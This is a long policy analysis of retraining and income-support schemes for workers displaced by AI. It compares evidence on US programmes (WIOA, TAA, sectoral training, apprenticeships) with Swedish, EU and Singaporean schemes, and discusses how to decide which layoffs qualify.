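If software replaces the customer service agent, her main public source of retraining is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). It covers workers laid off for any reason, but it offers much less than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) report in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* that about 500,000 people a year use WIOA's two main programmes for adults, and about 200,000 of them receive a training voucher. The vouchers cost $500 million a year, or about $2,500 each, whereas TAA spent an average of about $13,000 per trainee.

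Ordinary courses have raised pay only slightly on average. A few programmes that work closely with employers have raised it far more, though mostly for people they had screened first.

### What ordinary courses achieve

The best test of this kind of training is the WIA Gold Standard Evaluation, a randomised trial of the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. Some job seekers could get one-to-one counselling and money for a course, others could get counselling but no course money, and the rest could get only basic job-search help. Counselling raised employment and earnings. Jacobs (2025) reports in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that the course money brought no further gain in the 30 months after people enrolled, but adds that the evidence is inconclusive.

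The courses may still have helped the people who took them. People without WIA funding could pay for a course themselves or find another grant, so the trial measured the effect of extra funding rather than the effect of training itself. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a long course.

Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, compared more than 200 evaluations of training, job-search help and similar programmes. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year after people finished, but larger after two or three years, especially for training. Older workers and young people gained less than others. Slow gains are a particular problem for older workers, who have fewer working years left to benefit from them.

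In August 2026, the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised studies of retraining in the United States. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* reports that, for each person offered a place, employment rose by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its money through taxes and lower benefits, and the programmes roughly broke even overall. The education news site Work Shift reports slightly smaller gains, of about two points and $800 a year, from courses that took six months on average. What Works Growth's British review, *Employment training* (2016), also found positive but modest effects.

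An extra $1,000 a year would close only a tenth of the gap between the agent's old salary of $50,000 and the $40,000 she would earn at the hotel. If she took a six-month course instead of starting at the hotel, she would give up $20,000 in wages and receive $12,500 in unemployment benefits. It would take her more than seven years to earn back the $7,500 difference, and the gains from TAA training faded within ten years.

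She might do better or worse than that, because most people in the American trials were young or had low incomes, and few had lost a $50,000 salary.

### Pay gains among AI-exposed trainees

Most of these trials took place before employers used generative AI. Two newer studies use WIOA records to examine whether people leave occupations that machines could take over.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took WIOA courses with job seekers who got only search help. (Benjamin Hyman also worked on the TAA and wage insurance studies.) The economists paired each trainee with a job seeker who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad group of occupations and had similar AI exposure. Among those job seekers, they chose the closest match on age, sex, schooling, location and use of public benefits.

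An occupation counted as highly exposed if it scored above the median on a measure of how well machine learning could do its tasks. Karen Ni, one of the four economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed occupations in the sample.

In the August 2025 version of the paper, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches in the nine months after the programme. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees who aimed at AI-intensive occupations gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed occupations.

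The revised version by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues covers 1.9 million training spells from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.6 million. They find that trainees from exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 in 2022–2024, while those from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout. In August 2025, they had found that recent years accounted for most of the gains in both groups, and thought the tight labour market might explain this. They now attribute the improvement among exposed workers mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. The revised abstract no longer includes the 29% penalty, so that figure is best treated as provisional.

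A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than ten times the average in the randomised trials. Some of the difference could be real, since employers were short of workers in 2022 and may have hired newly trained people they would once have ignored. But some of it probably reflects who signs up. If a haulage firm is already willing to hire someone once she has a licence, she has a good reason to take a driving course. The person she is matched with may have the same age, schooling and former occupation but no such prospect. In the official evaluation of TAA, the trainees probably had worse prospects than their matches, because workers with good job offers had little reason to start a two-year course.

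The earnings records also stop three quarters after people leave the programme. The main comparison in the August version is limited to about 108,000 trainees because most training records lacked occupation codes. All of these trainees had earnings in every quarter the economists observed, but including people without steady earnings made little difference to the results.

Former customer service representatives mostly moved into physical work, such as driving trucks or moving goods, and away from AI-intensive work. The economists also built an AI Retrainability Index, which ranks occupations by how often trainees move into more AI-intensive work that pays better. Legal workers ranked first of 23 broad occupational groups, and office workers ranked 22nd.

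However, a high rank does not mean that a worker is safe from automation. Paralegals, the largest occupation in the legal group, often became insurance claims clerks, and software could well take over that job too.

### How many people left routine work

Jacobs and Canedy reach a gloomier conclusion from 23 million records of people who used WIOA's services, mostly between 2017 and 2023. They score each person's change of job with an index:

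index = 0.5 × change in pay + 0.25 × fall in routine mental tasks + 0.25 × fall in routine manual tasks

Each part runs from −1 to 1, and a person who returns to the same occupation at the same pay scores zero. If a clerk scored 0.2 for higher pay, 0.4 for less routine mental work and zero for manual work, her index would be 0.2. She would get a positive score even if she returned to her old occupation at slightly higher pay, so a positive score does not always mean that someone has escaped automation.

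The median score was 0.01, so the typical person's situation barely changed. Of those with adequate records, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. The two researchers conclude that WIOA rarely moves people into work less exposed to automation.

But only about 5% of participants received any training, because the records include millions of people who used only the public employment service. The 45% and 27% therefore mostly describe people who had help with a job search, and the quickest way back to work is often a job in a familiar field. Both figures are weak evidence about the effects of training.

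Among trainees, 61% had a positive score, compared with 58% of everyone else. About three quarters of trainees earned more than before, 29% moved to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks, and 39% moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks. Only about 22% of people without training made that last move. This is a sizeable difference, although Jacobs and Canedy describe the move away from routine work as slight. Some of the difference may be due to who chose to train.

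The scores probably make WIOA look more successful than it is. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the index only for people whose pay and occupation were on record before and after the programme, which excludes people who dropped out or never found work. Only 7.6% of trainees and 0.7% of other participants had complete records, so the scores are based on about 240,000 of the 23 million cases. Local offices that keep good records may also run better programmes.

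Missing records matter most for older workers, who are more likely to end up without a job. Even among workers with complete records, the share with a positive score was 65% at ages 20 to 24, 55% at ages 45 to 49, and 47% at ages 60 to 64.

The index measures exposure to automation by ordinary computers and industrial machines, which are good at routine tasks such as copying figures or packing boxes. Recent AI can also write and analyse. A packer who became a copywriter would score well for leaving routine work, even though AI might now reduce demand for copywriters. Jacobs and Canedy chose this older measure because AI had hardly affected jobs before 2023.

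### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' findings about trainees are closer than their headline results suggest. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, customer service was the most common occupation before training. Afterwards, truck driving was by far the most common, at 16%, and registered nursing accounted for another 5%. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues also found that some former customer service staff became truck drivers, and that few trainees returned to exactly the same occupation.

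Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found the largest gains from training in 2022–2024, while Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Jacobs and Canedy compared people with their own past, and most of those people had no training. If pay wasn't keeping up with prices, trainees could do worse than before and still do better than similar job seekers.

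The main disagreement is about whether training caused the gains. People often enter a programme after a few months of low earnings, so their pay would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Jacobs and Canedy think this explains much of the improvement, especially since trainees had earned only about half as much as other participants before they started. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues chose comparison workers whose earlier earnings turned out to be similar, which removes much of that problem but doesn't account for differences in motivation or job prospects. Given the small gains in randomised trials, the $2,900 is more likely an upper limit than a typical effect.

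Researchers also disagree about whether training works better when unemployment is high or low. Card, Kluve and Weber found some evidence that programmes for the unemployed do more when jobs are scarce. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found larger gains in tight labour markets. The evidence on TAA is mixed. Approved workers gained most in counties with high unemployment, but people who finished courses in the 2008 recession did badly. It is therefore unclear how well retraining would work if AI layoffs came during a downturn.

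### Courses that employers help design

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews randomised trials of eight sectoral training programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. The programmes screen applicants, teach them technical skills and workplace habits, and help them find jobs. Many stay in touch with graduates and their employers.

The table compares the earnings of people who were offered a place with those of applicants who were not.

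| Programme | Training | Gain in earnings in year two | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance: all four providers | 2 to 32 weeks, in fields such as IT, health care and manufacturing | 14% | At least 12% after six years |
| Per Scholas: one of the four | 15 weeks in IT | 26% | — |
| Project QUEST | One to three years at community college, mainly for health care | Some still studying | At least 12% after eleven years |
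| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, for ages 18 to 24 | 39% | 34% in year five |

These gains lasted much longer than those from most earlier training programmes. Per Scholas also succeeded in an earlier trial, which found a gain of 35% in the second year for people who started around 2004.

Work Shift reports that the best sectoral programmes have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. If such a course cost $13,000, the average for the 56 American studies, a graduate's extra pay would exceed the cost within three years. It would also restore at least half of the $10,000 a year the agent would lose at the hotel.

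Most of the extra earnings from WorkAdvance came from better jobs rather than more time in work. Two years after the program began, people with a place in it were more than twice as likely as those without one to work in the sector they had trained for, and they worked in higher-paying occupations and industries.

Katz and his co-authors suggest two reasons why employers and workers had not arranged this training themselves. A firm that pays for a widely recognised certificate may lose the worker to a rival, so firms provide too little of that training. Employers in well-paid fields also often overlook applicants without a degree or the usual work history, but a provider they trust can persuade them to interview such people.

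Trust alone probably doesn't explain the results. Two of the WorkAdvance providers initially placed many people directly into jobs but later gave more participants technical training first. The economists treat the change in results as only suggestive evidence that the training itself mattered.

### Who gets in, and whether others can copy it

Applicants to WorkAdvance needed maths and reading skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the provider, and one provider, Per Scholas, required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Some applicants had to pass a drug test. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which tends to exclude less motivated people.

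Screening cannot explain the difference between the two groups in each trial, because everyone in both groups had passed it. But it limits who the results apply to. A displacement fund that had to accept every laid-off worker would enrol many people these programmes would have turned away. Employers might also trust the fund's graduates less if part of what they valued was the provider's judgement about whom to send.

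The agent would probably pass the screen, but it's less clear that she would gain as much as the people in the trials, most of whom were out of work and had low incomes and no degree. Someone with fifteen years in an office may already be able to get the jobs that an entry-level certificate opens to others. Roodman and Massenkoff also caution that sectoral programmes do not suit skilled professionals, who could need years of study to earn what they used to.

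New providers have often failed to reproduce the best results. St. Nick's Alliance, one of the four WorkAdvance providers, raised earnings very little despite about ten years' experience of vocational training. Roodman and Massenkoff think it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand. However, two other WorkAdvance providers raised earnings with essentially new programmes built for the trial. A government could reasonably pay for expansion now, as Roodman and Massenkoff recommend, but it should not expect hundreds of new programmes to match Per Scholas in their first years.

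As with wage insurance, a larger training programme could help its trainees partly by getting them jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Jacobs points out that sectoral training may change who gets the good jobs without increasing their number. A few hundred trainees in New York would hardly affect other applicants' chances, but a national programme for displaced office workers might.

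The follow-ups also mostly predate generative AI. WorkAdvance enrolled people between 2011 and 2013, when a certificate in IT support led to a job that software could not do. Per Scholas's results do not show that the same certificate, earned in 2026, would hold its value for a decade.

### Apprenticeships

An apprentice earns a wage while learning and already has a job in the new field. Third Way's plan favours apprenticeships, but they are still rare in the American system, at about 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

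Jacobs and Canedy call the evidence for employer-led programmes, particularly apprenticeships, convincing. In their data, 71% of registered apprentices had a positive score, compared with 58% of people with no training. But the average pay component of the score was the same in both groups, and apprentices moved no further from routine work. The highest share, 73%, was for a short job-readiness course, but only about 60 people on it had complete records, so small differences in this ranking mean little.

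Employers also choose their apprentices, and the people they choose would probably have done better than the average job seeker even without the apprenticeship. Jacobs and Canedy tried to adjust for this by matching and found possible benefits from apprenticeships, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Roodman and Massenkoff's review of randomised studies left out apprenticeships.

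France heavily subsidized each apprenticeship and more than doubled its number of apprentices in five years, to about a million. In a paper described by Work Shift, the adviser and researcher Rachel Lipson regards apprenticeships as one of the safer options for young workers. She warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that skills specific to one job can become obsolete. Apprenticeships also depend on employers who are hiring, and such employers could be hard to find just when many workers need a new occupation.

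### What insurance money can and cannot fix

A displacement fund can pay course fees and support people while they study. Most states provide 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, just long enough for an average six-month course. In Florida, the agent's benefits would stop after 12 weeks, before she could finish a 15-week course like the one at Per Scholas. Training as a nurse might take her up to three years, so she would need income for longer, such as extended unemployment insurance or something like Sweden's study support.

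Living costs make it hard for many people to retrain. In *(404) Job Not Found*, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) describe workers who want to learn about AI but cannot fit a course around what they must do to get by. A weekly allowance would let some of them work fewer hours or pay for child care.

Paying course fees is less clearly useful. In the WIA trial, counselling helped people but extra course money did not. American trainees can choose among more than 75,000 courses but have no figures for comparing how graduates fare, according to research by David Deming that Jacobs and Canedy cite. If the agent used a $13,000 voucher for a course that local employers ignore, a larger voucher would not help her, but a counsellor who knew which courses' graduates had found work might.

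More money alone will not improve weak courses either. Deming estimates that about 40% of WIOA participants go into low-paid support jobs with little chance of promotion, such as nursing assistant. Oduro and Akanegbu find that online courses and boot camps in AI also often lead to short-term, badly paid work. Official statistics can make such results look good. About 70% of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving, but that figure has no comparison group and includes people who took large pay cuts. If the agent became a nursing assistant, she would have a new job and a new skill, but probably a much lower income.

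A fund could pay only for courses whose graduates find well-paid work in the field, or hold back part of the fee until they do. Colleges would then have a reason to improve their courses, but also to turn away people who are hard to place, including many older workers. The fund could not easily correct for this by predicting who will benefit. Jacobs and Canedy's statistical model used each person's background, location and type of programme to predict whether they would have a positive score. It was right 72% of the time, while guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 60% of the time.

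The hardest problem is knowing which occupations will still need people. In 1962 Congress created the first large federal training programme, partly to help workers displaced by automation. According to Jacobs, it typically trained women for clerical and administrative jobs. Computers have since taken over much of that work. Employers can tell a college which workers they need this year, but the agent has about twenty years left to work. Truck driving, the most common destination for trainees, is a reasonable choice today but will be a poor one if driverless trucks spread quickly.

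A worker who trains for the wrong occupation can try again more easily after a 15-week course than after a two-year one. But the skills taught in short courses may lose their value sooner, which is how Hyman explains the fading gains from TAA.

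## Permanent funds for laid-off workers in Sweden, the EU and Singapore

Sweden, the European Union and Singapore already run permanent schemes for people who lose their jobs. Only Sweden's job security councils collect money from employers in advance, as an AI displacement fund might. Taxpayers finance the others, including a second Swedish scheme that pays people to study mid-career.

| Scheme | Who pays | What starts the help | What the worker gets | When it begins |
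|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: job security councils | Employers, through a fee on wages | Redundancy | A personal coach and sometimes a short course | Usually before the last day at work |
| Sweden: study support | The government, with top-ups under some collective agreements | An application to study; no layoff needed | 80% of former pay, up to a cap, for at most 44 weeks | When the course starts |
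| EU: Globalisation Adjustment Fund | Mostly the EU budget | A large restructuring | Training and help finding work | After a layoff and, since 2026, sometimes before it |
| Singapore: Jobseeker Support | The government | Involuntary job loss and a low or middle income | Up to S$6,000 over six months | After the job ends |

### Sweden's job security councils

Unions and employers set up job security councils under collective agreements to help laid-off workers. White-collar workers pressed for the first agreement in the 1970s because they thought the public employment service did too little for them. By 2018 such agreements covered about 60% of the labour force (Andersson 2018, *Early counselling of displaced workers*).

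Andersson studied TSL, the council for about 900,000 blue-collar workers in private firms. Employers pay it 0.3% of their wage bill every year, whether or not they lay anyone off. In a layoff, the employer and the union apply together for the workers and choose a coaching firm from TSL's approved list. If the employer has gone bankrupt, the union applies alone. Workers qualify after 12 consecutive months with employers in the scheme, and they don't have to be union members.

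The coach helps with CVs, applications and interviews for up to a year after the job ends. More than 85% of the workers in Andersson's sample started coaching before their last day at work. In a 2013 TSL survey, the median worker met the coach only three times. The coaching firm received SEK 22,000 (about $2,500) per worker, and it could collect the full amount whether or not the worker found a job. From 2006 to 2012, the years Andersson studied, TSL rarely paid for courses, and then only for those that would lead to a definite job, such as a course for a forklift licence. It has allowed more training since 2017.

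Since October 2022, people whose employers have no collective agreement can get similar help from a public organisation run by the government agency Kammarkollegiet. In February 2026 the agency published the first follow-up to cover most of the Swedish organisations, *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*. About 37,000 people a year start this support. People made redundant typically start 60 to 80 days before their last day at work. If the customer service agent worked in Stockholm, she could expect to meet a coach about two months before her job ended.

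### Why a high placement rate proves little

TRR, the council for white-collar workers in private firms, placed 88% of laid-off workers in new jobs in 2016, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have found work without TRR's help. In Andersson's sample, which included many people who never had a coach, 93% found a new job by the end of the follow-up.

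Kammarkollegiet's figures have the same limitation. About half of the people made redundant never became unemployed, although some of them had retired or gone on sick leave. Between 37% and 41% of participants had a permanent job when their support ended, or after 12 months if it was still running. Another 13% to 16% had a temporary job, and 5% to 7% were studying. Around a fifth were still getting help. The agency tracks whether people have work and in which industry, but not what they earn.

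Some of the coaching may have been unnecessary. Redundant workers were most likely to leave the programme in the first week, when about 6% did, compared with 2% to 2.5% in a typical later week. Kammarkollegiet thinks some of them would have managed without help.

### What the coaching changed

Andersson was the first to measure the effect of a council. She compared workers who had just met the 12-month requirement with those who had just missed it, 2,449 people in all, each within three months of the cutoff. Coaching had no significant effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they stayed so, their pay in the next job or their income over two years.

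The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from coaching. Coached workers could have been unemployed for anywhere from about 50 days less than the others to about 95 days more. The people near the cutoff were also unlikely to benefit much, since they had all found a job about a year earlier and knew how to look for one. Many lost their jobs in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when the coaches were unusually busy. An agent who has spent fifteen years with one employer might gain more.

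Andersson found that coached workers were 42 percentage points more likely to stay in their next job for at least 18 months, although the true effect could be as small as 13 points. Workers under 25 accounted for all of this gain. Coaching also made people 21 points less likely to go into higher education in the second year after the layoff. The two results may be connected, because people who leave a job for university shorten their time in that job. Whether coaches help young workers by steering them towards steady work and away from a degree depends on how long that work will exist.

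Starting earlier made no clear difference either. This seems to conflict with a Swedish research project, summarised in Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Displaced workers*, which found that people search more effectively while they still have a job. Both findings could be right, because a long notice period already gives people time to search while employed, and three meetings with a coach may add little to that.

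### Paying people to study in mid-career

Sweden's study support began in October 2022 as part of a deal on employment law that also gave employers more freedom to choose whom they lay off. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months. They do not need to have lost a job or be about to lose one.

The grant covers 80% of former pay, up to SEK 5,580 a week in 2025, and people can borrow up to SEK 3,516 a week more, according to *Studiestödet 2025* (2026), from the student finance agency CSN. Recipients had earned SEK 448,900 a year on average, and at that salary the maximum grant replaces about 65% of former pay. Some collective agreements add a top-up. The support lasts for 44 weeks of full-time study, about one academic year. Ordinary American unemployment insurance usually pays less, and for a shorter time.

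The scheme started badly. In the first year, more than 47,000 people applied, but there was money for almost 9,000, and CSN did not have the staff to process the applications (Omställningsfonden, *Längtan efter livslångt lärande*, 2023). Hjortsberg's *Omställningsstudiestödet* (2025) attributes these problems to a short preparation time, missing computer systems, complicated rules and a large number of ineligible applicants. CSN also disagreed with the unions and employers about what the law meant by a course that would "strengthen" someone's position. CSN wanted the course to improve the applicant's present position, while the unions and employers thought people should be free to choose.

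The government spent only SEK 625 million of the SEK 1,360 million it had budgeted for 2023, mainly because decisions were slow, according to Fredriksson and Seim (2024) in *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?*. After changes to the rules, 20,900 people received support in 2025, 68% more than the year before, but CSN still paid out only about SEK 2 billion in grants, less than half of the SEK 4.4 billion available. A further speed-up looks unlikely, because in 2026 the social insurance agency, which works out each applicant's former income, reported that the agencies had found no other cost-effective way to shorten the wait (Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd*).

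### Who got the money, and whether it changed anything

Fredriksson and Seim matched the first two rounds of applications to official records. People in the occupations most threatened by AI were less likely than others to apply, though the measure of AI risk is based on patents and dates from 2018, before chatbots. People with a higher personal risk of unemployment applied more often but were less likely to be approved. When that risk was 5 percentage points higher, the chance of approval was 12 points lower.

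CSN's application process favoured the workers least at risk of unemployment, though no official intended this. CSN handled applications in the order they arrived, and well-educated people tended to apply as soon as the round opened. It also gave great weight to opinions from the job security councils and similar organisations. Applicants with such an opinion were 68 percentage points more likely to succeed, and people at high risk of unemployment were less likely to have one.

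More damagingly, the two economists also found that successful and rejected applicants were about equally likely to stop earning once courses had begun. If the rejected applicants were studying too, the grants mostly paid for education that would have happened anyway.

Comparing the two groups may miss an effect of the grants, because the hope of getting one could have drawn both groups into education. Decisions were so slow in those rounds that many people probably had to start a course before they knew whether they would be paid. Hjortsberg argues that a fair evaluation is possible only once applicants get an answer before their course starts, which he expected from 2025. The data also end within a year of the application, too early to show how the courses affected pay.

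Fredriksson and Seim would restrict the support to people who have been given notice. That would make it much more like a displacement fund and keep most of the money away from people in secure jobs. It would also exclude anyone who expects software to replace them and wants to leave before being given notice.

### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

Despite its name, the European fund also covers job losses from technological and environmental change, according to the European Parliament's official summary of the new rules, *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026). If a company in Spain replaced a large call centre with software, its workers could in principle get help. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) does not cover such layoffs.

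The fund is designed for large layoffs. Its 2021 rules generally require at least 200 job losses, either at one company and its suppliers or in one industry and region. Small firms across a country could lay off thousands of bookkeepers, two or three at a time, without ever meeting that condition.

In 2026 the EU extended the fund to workers who are about to lose their jobs. Previously it helped people only after they had lost them. Parliament approved the change in April by 566 votes to 67, and member governments adopted it in May, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU expands globalisation fund to aid workers before redundancies hit*. A restructuring company can ask for help for its own staff and for workers at its suppliers and customers, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement* (2026).

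Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement reached with EU Council* lists tight limits on the extension. At least 40% of the fund's yearly maximum is reserved for people who have already lost their jobs. Each claim for workers at risk is limited to €4 million, so if a company planned to cut 4,000 jobs, the EU would pay at most €1,000 per worker. That might buy some coaching or a short course, but not a year of retraining. Applications must arrive within 14 weeks of the company telling the authorities about the redundancies, and an application made at the deadline would be too late for anyone with a short notice period.

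### Singapore's Jobseeker Support

Singapore's scheme, SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, opened to citizens in April 2025 and to permanent residents in early 2026. Applicants must have lost their jobs involuntarily, worked for at least six of the past 12 months and earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average, according to Workforce Singapore's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*. To be paid, they must earn points through activities such as attending career fairs and meeting a career coach. The scheme pays at most S$6,000 over six months, an average of S$1,000 a month, which is a fifth of former pay for someone who earned S$5,000.

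Singapore has turned down most applicants to its Jobseeker Support scheme. The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025) reports that the government received over 7,200 applications from April to August 2025 and approved about 40%. One of the main reasons for rejection was that applicants had not lost their jobs involuntarily. The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, defended this by saying that the scheme was not meant for people who had chosen to leave, according to the explainer site Maju. In all of 2025, the government approved just over 4,000 of more than 10,000 applications, according to Batam News Asia's *Jobseeker support in Singapore* (2026).

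By the end of 2025 the scheme had helped more than 3,500 people, of whom over 1,800 had since found new jobs (Ministry of Manpower, *Building Workplaces that Work for All*, 2026). That share, about half, is hard to interpret because some of the others had only just joined, and the ministry doesn't provide a comparison group or report what the new jobs pay.

The income ceiling is a problem for office workers, as in the American wage insurance scheme. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked how many older professionals it excluded. The ministry said in its *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026) that about 4,200 professionals, managers, executives and technicians aged 45 to 59 were laid off in 2025, up from 3,200 the year before. According to the question, many had earned more than S$5,000 a month.

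Singapore also tries to reach workers before they lose their jobs. A government taskforce contacts all the local workers whose layoffs employers report. According to the news site People Matters, about two thirds of those it helped before their last day in the first seven months of 2025 found a job within six months, a higher rate than for laid-off residents in general. But employers who give early warning may also have staff who are easier to place. A notification counted as early if it arrived at least two weeks before the workers' last day, which is short notice by Swedish standards. In 2025, 73% of employers' notifications met that threshold.

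A separate system supports training. Citizens aged 40 and over can have up to 90% of the fees for selected courses covered, and some also receive a training allowance while they study. In August 2026 another member of parliament asked whether the government tracked people who finished such courses and then took lower-paid work. The ministry replied that its reviews of these programmes include wage outcomes (*Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes*, 2026).

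### What another country could copy

The easiest part of the Swedish scheme to copy is enrolment. The employer and the union file the application, so workers don't have to find out about the programme, work out whether they qualify and fill in a form in the week they lose their job. At firms that belonged to TSL, 64% of the blue-collar workers given notice took up coaching. That is a larger share than used TAA, although accepting a coach is a smaller commitment than starting a two-year course. Low take-up has weakened nearly every American scheme, and having the employer and union apply is a fairly cheap remedy.

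The remedy partly depends on unions, because an employer in a hurry has little reason to complete the paperwork unless a union insists. Most American workplaces have no union, which is also an obstacle to Hertel-Fernandez's plan for union-run funds. Sweden's public organisation shows that a government can do some of what a union would. A law could also require employers to register workers with a fund on the day they give notice.

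A coach can start helping two months before a worker's last day only if the worker has at least two months' notice, so a country with shorter notice periods would need to lengthen them for a fund to offer the same early help. The Swedish evidence that early coaching speeds up the return to work is weak. The case for it rests more on common sense and on research showing that people search for work better while they are employed.

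Other strengths of these schemes depend on layoffs being fairly few and spread out. When the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt, almost 5% of the working-age population of Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, started transition support in the first half of 2025. A national system could absorb that because most other towns were not in the same position. But SNS's *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023) finds that layoffs that are large for the local labour market do some of the worst damage to workers. Coaching can't fix a shortage of local employers. If software eliminated one occupation across the country, people in every town would be looking for new work at once, and the coaching firms would be as overloaded as they were in 2009.

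Singapore's scheme is also tiny. It helped about 3,500 people in its first nine months, while displaced workers in the United States number in the millions. Singapore's ministry can telephone everyone who is laid off, but doing the same in the United States would take far more staff. TSL's 0.3% fee is not a guide to what an AI fund should charge, because it mainly pays for coaching, and replacing people's wages for a year would cost many times more.

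## How to decide who qualifies

Sweden's job security councils help workers who are made redundant, whatever the reason. A scheme only for workers who lost their jobs to AI would need officials to establish the cause of each layoff, which is sometimes impossible even with complete information.

Suppose an insurer has ten claims clerks and buys software that reads claims. A year later it has four clerks. It also lost a fifth of its customers that year, so it would have needed only eight clerks even without the software. The insurer therefore cut two jobs because it lost customers and four because of the software, but there is no fact about which four of the six clerks lost their jobs to AI. A law that covered only jobs lost entirely because of AI would probably exclude all six, while one that covered any job loss to which AI contributed would include them all.

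People at firms that don't use AI can also lose their jobs because of it. A translation agency might close because its customers now use a chatbot, or because a rival that uses one charges half as much.

### Proof of cause

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had rules for both problems. Laid-off workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor. According to Hyman and colleagues, an investigator then checked whether imports had reduced the firm's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or it supplied or bought from another firm that trade had affected in one of those ways. The decision covered everyone laid off from the plant in a set period, so nobody had to show which workers had lost their jobs to imports.

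Investigators could subpoena confidential company records. They still had to use considerable judgment, because new technology could also be cutting jobs at the same plant. Over the life of the programme they certified 60.6% of petitions, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator handled the case.

An AI scheme could use similar links, but the evidence would usually be harder to find. Imports leave customs records and invoices, but a firm might pay for one AI subscription that all its staff use, and the bill would not show whose work the software replaced. The investigator would depend heavily on what managers said. Managers could exaggerate the software's role to help their former staff, or blame weak sales to avoid bad publicity or a levy.

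This test would wrongly exclude people whose employers kept poor records and people at small firms where nobody filed a petition, and it would wrongly include some people whose investigator was lenient. It is also the slowest of the five tests, and many people cannot wait long. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37% of respondents could not have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

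### A list of exposed occupations

Checking a job title is much quicker than investigating a plant. The government could publish a list of occupations that AI threatens and pay anyone laid off from one of them, but it would have to predict those occupations correctly. According to The Argument, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. The occupation is now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have served no purpose.

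Measures of AI exposure would not solve this problem, because they don't show which jobs employers will cut. Even a good list of occupations would lead to wrong decisions about some workers. A customer service agent would qualify even if she lost her job because her employer went bankrupt after a fraud. If an employer replaced a stock planner with software but few others were doing the same, the planner would not qualify. Employers could also change job titles shortly before a layoff, and officials would have little to check the new titles against because payroll tax records in most states don't include occupations.

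### The employer's declaration

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws already require large employers to notify governments and staff of plant closures and mass layoffs, usually 60 days ahead. If eligibility for benefits depended on what the employer wrote in that notice, officials could approve workers before their last day.

Since March 2025, New York has required employers to tick a box on their layoff notices if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and to name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review.

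Employers across the country seem much more willing to mention AI in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). These figures cover different places and dates from the New York notices, so they don't prove that anyone gave the state a false answer.

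But companies have reasons to tell investors one thing and officials another. *SB 951* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. In the survey, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

Two more states have since passed reporting rules. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to state in layoff notices whether the layoffs are related to "the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or another technology, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 951 on 30 September, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027.

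The Californian rule applies when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, 2026). Employers must report how many jobs the technology replaced, which tasks it will take over and what type of system it is. An earlier draft covered only layoffs caused entirely by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that this would be nearly impossible to prove. The committee agreed, and the bill's author widened the wording.

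There is no national rule. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, but Congress has not passed it.

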